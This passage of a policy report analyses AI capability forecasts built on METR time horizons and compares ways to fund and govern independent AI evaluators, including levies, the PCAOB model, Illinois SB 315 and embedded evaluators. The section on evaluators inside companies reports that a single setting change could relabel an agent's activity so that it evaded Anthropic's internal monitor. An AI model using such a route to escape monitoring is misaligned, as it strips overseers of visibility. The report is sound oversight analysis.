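Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to predict that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Members of the LEAP panel forecast METR's 80% horizon. The AI Futures timelines model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, uses the trend to estimate when AI will be able to automate coding.

For forecasts like these, an error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the level. If METR's horizons were all twice as long as they should be, models would reach any given horizon one doubling later than forecast, or about four months at a doubling time of 131 days. Even Naam's factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or less than two years. But the gap between forecasts that use doubling times of 165 and 131 days keeps growing. Over two years, the horizon would rise about 22-fold at the slower rate and 48-fold at the faster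 one. Naam's more serious claim may therefore be that the horizon in OpenAI's own data has been growing much more slowly than in the extrapolations.

Assumptions about future growth can matter even more. The AI Futures model has a setting for how quickly growth in the horizon will speed up, and Kwa writes that changing it can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on what the setting should be. Better measurements of today's models would probably narrow that range only slightly.

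### What aggregators do about the faults

Many aggregators do something to correct for faults in their sources. The arguments from underfunding and dependence are both based on the assumption that they don't, which is too sweeping.

| Correction | Example | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats | Stanford HAI's chapter warns that the incident database favours English-language media | The number itself, which its takeaways repeat without the warning |
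| Several sources | METR's report on four AI companies used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and private company information | Any error the sources share |
| Wide intervals | Cotra quotes a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | Errors in task times, which METR's intervals don't include |
| A new estimate | Cotra raised a forecast from 24 hours to over 100 | Mistakes in the forecaster's own judgment |

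The report on the four companies is probably the best example of using several sources. The March–June edition of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its findings on capability also drew on public evidence of what AI had done in the real world, and on the absence of evidence where METR would have expected some. These sources have different weaknesses, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement among dashboards that reuse a single test.

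Cotra went further and revised a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the best model's time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours the next month. METR's task set was nearly saturated, so Cotra didn't take that figure literally and looked at other evidence. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra concluded that the true horizon would probably pass 100 hours by the end of the year, even if METR couldn't measure it.

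Few aggregators have Cotra's inside knowledge of METR's tasks, but some corrections don't require inside knowledge. Stanford HAI could have written that true incidents rose by between 29% and 94% if coverage changed by up to a fifth. That range would still have depended on a guess about coverage, but it would have shown readers how much the headline figure depends on such a guess. So the premise seems to hold better for dashboards and lists of takeaways, which mostly repeat a number, than for forecasts, whose writers must decide how much to trust it.

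### Poor inputs or poor judgment?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
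|---|---|---|
| 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
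| AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | Apparently solved one in September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' delayed survey of December 2024. Its respondents may not have been typical of AI researchers, but that can't easily explain a gap of almost 30 years.

Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. One was misreading good data. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that, at the low end of a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who expects the second step to go only from 10% to 12% will forecast far too little progress, even from accurate scores.

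The other reason was uncertainty about the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster rate would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Better data might have settled the question sooner, so the inputs were partly to blame.

Cotra faced the same choice in her January forecast, and METR's figures let us separate the two causes. The table starts from a five-hour horizon, roughly that of the best model measured at the time, and applies a year of growth at three of METR's doubling times.

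| Doubling time | Data behind it | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019, old tasks | 18 hours |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, old tasks | 51 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new tasks | 86 hours |

Using the recent trend instead of the long one nearly triples the forecast without any new data. METR replaced its old tasks with new ones two weeks after Cotra's forecast, and using the new tasks raises the result by another two-thirds. In this case, the forecaster's choice of trend mattered more than the flaw in the old tasks.

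Forecasters sometimes do better with the same inputs. Epoch AI looked at a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 points, on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was for a year later, and Todd had at least as much data, so the difference is hard to attribute to the benchmark.

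Todd's results are weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. Nearly all the misses could have come from a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, so they are far from independent. Todd also chose which forecasts to include and was one of the forecasters.

Benchmark scores would also be too high if developers' models had been trained on the test questions, and forecasters who had judged the models' real abilities correctly would then look too pessimistic. Scoring forecasts on benchmarks can't detect a fault that affects both a forecast's inputs and the outcome it is scored against. But revenue and solved mathematics problems don't depend on benchmark scores, and both also exceeded the forecasts, so inflated scores are unlikely to be the main reason that people expected too little.

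## Ways to pay for measurement and the risks of each

Paying for measurements differently could reduce some of the faults that reach dashboards and forecasts. Any arrangement must specify who pays, who chooses the measurer, who gives the measurer access and who controls publication. The table shows five arrangements in their usual forms.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the measurer | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
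|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer contract | The measured company | The company | The company | The contract, which may let the company redact or veto |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individuals | The donor | The company, for anything private | The measurer, within any access agreement |
| Sponsorship or sale of data | Users of the data | The users, by buying | Nobody, if the sources are public | The measurer |
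| Government budget | Taxpayers | A ministry or agency | The company, unless a law compels it | The agency |
| Compulsory levy | All the companies it covers | The fund | The company, unless a law compels it | The fund's rules |

Each row has a different payer, but in all of them companies control access to their private systems unless a law requires them to provide it. A new source of money can therefore end *financial dependence* on companies without changing *access dependence*.

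### Developer contracts

Under a developer contract, the company that creates a risk pays to measure it. The work can start quickly. Anthropic, for example, hired Accenture without waiting for a foundation or parliament to fund the work. The company also has a practical reason to give access to an evaluator it is paying.

The company picks the evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for such contracts may end up "rubber stamping" their clients' claims, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The company may also choose when to be assessed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off assessment when they expect it to go well.

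Price competition can lower quality even if nobody wants a lenient result. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that auditors need rules so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, a superficial one costs $500,000, and either would satisfy a customer or a regulator, most companies will buy the cheaper one.

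These contracts can protect the current evaluation by fixing the fee in advance, ruling out payment by result and stopping the company from cancelling early. But such terms do little about the evaluator's hope of winning the next contract. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under safeguards too, and many still filed false readings.

### Philanthropy

Foundations can pay for work that no company wants to buy and make the results free for everyone. METR can refuse money from companies because it gets enough from donors.

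Philanthropy depends on a few people's priorities. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls it too unpredictable and too small to support a large field of evaluators. A foundation's donors may also own shares in AI companies, as critics say Coefficient Giving's donors do.

An endowment would make funding more predictable. If the AI Incident Database received $2.5 million and spent 4% of it a year, it would have $100,000 annually for as long as investment returns covered the spending. That is about a ninth of Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI. The donor could no longer withhold the next grant, which is good for independence but probably explains why foundations seldom fund endowments. Endowments are much less practical for evaluators, because one that spends $20 million a year would need $500 million.

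### Sponsorship and the sale of data

Customers who use data at work can provide steadier income than foundations, and they lose out if the data is wrong.

But they will pay mainly for the data they need, and some may want a slanted result, as in the experiment with investor-paid credit ratings.

A producer can limit both problems by having many small sponsors and selling them services, such as faster downloads and technical support, while keeping the data open. Twenty sponsors at $5,000 each would provide $100,000, and losing one would cut that income by only 5%. The contracts should give sponsors no say over what counts as an incident or where editors search. This could work well for incident records and compute data, but it is less promising for surveys about extinction because few businesses need the answers.

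### Government budgets

A government can fund work that benefits everyone without needing to sell it. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Government testers can also use classified information on weapons, and governments can pass laws that compel access.

Ministers can dislike a result as much as companies can. Official statisticians rely on *professional independence*, which means the government pays but the agency decides on professional grounds how to collect, process and present data. The non-binding UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, say these decisions should follow "strictly professional considerations", including scientific principles and professional ethics. They also say that agencies should explain their methods and may comment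 publicly when someone misuses their figures.

This kind of independence was tested in the United States in 2025. On 1 August BLS, the US labour statistics agency, reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Revisions are routine, because many employers answer the survey late, but these were unusually large. Hours later President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Career staff produce the estimates, and the commissioner sees them only when they are final. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law allows a president to end it early.

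The dismissal went against professional independence, because McEntarfer lost the job over a result, not a demonstrated fault in the method. BLS still published bad news a month later, when it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. Career staff and fixed procedures seem to have protected the numbers in the short run. The long-run effects are harder to see. A later commissioner might delay a change of method that would lower the figures, and the public might stop believing sound figures.

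Public money frees a measurer from AI companies but can make it depend on politicians. Governments could reduce this risk by allowing dismissal only for misconduct, setting budgets for several years and fixing publication dates in advance. Fixed dates, which BLS already had, make delays obvious. Other funders would still be useful. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget fell.

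### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

With a *pooled fund*, companies pay for evaluations but don't choose the evaluator. A company that dislikes a result can't switch to a more lenient evaluator, and evaluators don't have to please the companies to get work.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Donors could also contribute. At 2025 spending levels, they estimate that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million a year, about eight times what Open Philanthropy apparently spent on evaluations and benchmarks in 2024.

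The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The nonprofit would set entry requirements, approve methods and rotate assessors so that none spent too long with one company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

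The proposal's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, at least at first. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to start the fund. Their historical model is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. It began with an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The entrepreneurs had a strong reason to pay because an exploding boiler destroys its owner's property, whereas an AI developer might bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Koivula and Tlaie accept that liability laws would have to give developers a stronger incentive.

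Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contribution. A developer that rents its computing from cloud companies can have high costs but little capital spending, so it would pay too little. The fund's income would fall whenever companies built fewer data centres, even if their models were becoming more dangerous. Basing the contribution on the compute a developer uses would fix the first problem, and a reserve would help with the second.

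### How a compulsory levy works in US auditing

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud.

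A levy has financed the PCAOB ever since:

1. The PCAOB draws up a yearly budget, which was about $400 million for 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has to approve it.
2. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, and on brokers and dealers.
3. Each listed company pays in proportion to its stock market value, and the smallest pay nothing. A company with 2% of the total value pays 2% of the listed companies' part.
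4. If a company hasn't paid, its auditor may not sign a clean opinion on its accounts.

The PCAOB uses the money to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years.

The levy doesn't pay for the audits, though. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is a good precedent for funding a supervisor but not for a fund that hires evaluators. The Gujarat experiment, which paid auditors from a central pool and assigned them at random, is much closer to such a fund.

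The PCAOB's inspections suggest that supervising client-paid auditors isn't enough. In 46% of the audits its staff examined in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The share was 40% in 2022 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

A supervisor can also have trouble staying independent. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges involving leaked lists of the audits PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. Former PCAOB staff who had joined KPMG helped obtain the lists. AI evaluators and developers hire from an even smaller group of specialists.

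The levy protects the PCAOB from yearly budget fights in Congress, but not from politicians who want to get rid of it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, as part of a tax and spending bill. The plan failed on procedural grounds in the Senate. In July the PCAOB's chair resigned at the SEC chairman's request.

### A levy with only a few payers

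The PCAOB collects from thousands of companies, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. An AI levy would have few payers. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic split the levy in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates of their compute at the end of 2025, they would pay about 39%, 35% and 26%. Each would also have a new reason to dispute those estimates, because they would determine how much it paid.

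An AI levy would need to apply wherever a developer sells its models, so that no company could escape it by choosing a friendlier regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by compulsory fees from the banks it supervised, but those banks could switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual, which provided 12–15% of the office's revenue, failed in 2008. A US Senate investigation found that the office had been too deferential to the bank, and Congress later abolished the office.

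A levy on the largest developers could also fund too narrow a set of measurements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A fund that paid only for tests of catastrophic risk would not support incident records, which most obviously lack money. Reserving 1% of a $150 million fund for incident records would provide $1.5 million a year, 15 times Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to the AI Incident Database.

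There are other ways to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. That seems promising for ordinary failures, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks may be global and affect everyone at once, which would make them hard to insure. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

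### Who should develop which tests

A ministry or a pooled fund still has to decide who gets the money. Thurnherr and colleagues offer criteria for this in their Oxford memo on who should develop AI evaluations, meaning who should design the tests, whether or not the same people later run them. Four criteria concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is
- whether the work needs classified information
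- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how strong an incentive the developer of the test has to prevent the harm

The others concern how much access to a model the method requires, what it costs, which technical skills it takes and how easily someone else can check that the test works.

Under the memo's approach, a funder first identifies who can develop the test, then asks which of them would be fastest and which are independent enough for a risk of that size. For a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, the memo favours government institutes, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For a test of whether a model helps novices with unclassified information, it suggests funding several outside organisations. Governments might also require AI companies to develop such tests, as long as others can check them.

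The two questions in the second step will often support opposite choices. An AI company may well be the fastest because it has the model, the data and the staff, but it also has the largest conflict of interest. The memo suggests asking whether a public body could tell if the company had built a bad test. This works well for a set of questions with known answers, but less well for a test of whether a model would deceive its developer, because there is no agreed answer to compare the result with.

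Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies negotiate access for outside evaluators. An evaluator that got access through a government institute would have less reason to fear losing it after a harsh report. A company could still refuse the institute access unless the law required it to cooperate.

### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

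The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, settles auditors' access fairly well. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

The payment arrangement favours the developer, which chooses the auditor and may pay it, though the fee can't depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, and may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. The auditor must list any conflicts of interest among its staff. Almost none of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined gave this information.

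The Senate's version also includes a small levy, through which large developers share the state's cost of administering the law. As with the PCAOB, the money goes to the supervisor, not to the auditors.

The auditor also checks only whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

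Other states have struggled to go this far. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during negotiations that industry strongly influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 to require independent evaluations of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the provision was still stuck in talks with the House in early December. It will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

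### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators have had the deepest access so far, but mostly because companies volunteered it. In METR's first pilot, in March 2026, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. METR found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it never reached the monitor. Someone testing the model from outside could hardly have found this.

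Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. They follow the conditions on commercial ties and payment in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. These terms determine what an evaluator may see and publish, but an evaluator could work under them while being paid by a developer, a foundation or a government.

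Charnock and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and that the main regulator of national banks keeps staff permanently inside the largest ones. Both regulators employ these inspectors directly and recover most of their costs through compulsory fees on the industry. The inspected companies can't choose their inspectors or withdraw access. This arrangement is probably a better precedent for embedded AI evaluators than the PCAOB.

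### Proposals for federal law

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal law, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that would require developers to have at least one qualified independent evaluator review their tests and risk reports. The Decoder reports that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. Assignment would improve on the Illinois law because developers would no longer choose their evaluators. Anthropic says in the summary that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have funding, but not how they should divide the cost.

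Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A duty to host evaluators would secure their access, but lawmakers would need a separate rule on who pays them. The principles are an outline rather than a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they were received coldly outside Anthropic.

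Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make access compulsory. Unless the final texts add a levy on developers, Congress would probably fund the regulator through the annual budget, so its evaluators would be exposed to the same political pressure as BLS.

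### Should evaluations without consequences get less money?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think evaluators already get too much money. They argue that a test reduces risk only if a bad result stops a model, and that few rules require this, so donors and taxpayers are giving AI companies free testing and good publicity. They also object that voluntary testing leaves outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when developers should have to show that it is safe. They think the money would do more good in a campaign for binding law.

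Defenders of evaluation reply that the EU and several US states have begun to introduce binding rules, and that a law requiring audits is useless if nobody can carry them out. Evaluators can't build methods and train staff in the few months before a law takes effect. Findings can also lead to changes that no law requires. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious problems METR found in its monitoring.

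The campaigners are right that the consequences are weak. Under the Illinois law, a developer that skips its audit or breaks its own safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Every company the law covers has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is at most 0.002%. Some developers might lose less money by paying the fine than by delaying a model by a day.

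This seems a better argument for larger penalties than for smaller evaluation budgets. A regulator that could block a model but not reliably test it would have to trust the developer or guess. The objection is more convincing against particular projects, such as another capability benchmark that no regulator or developer uses to make decisions. Before paying for a test of dangerous capabilities, a funder could ask the developer to state publicly what it would do if the model failed.
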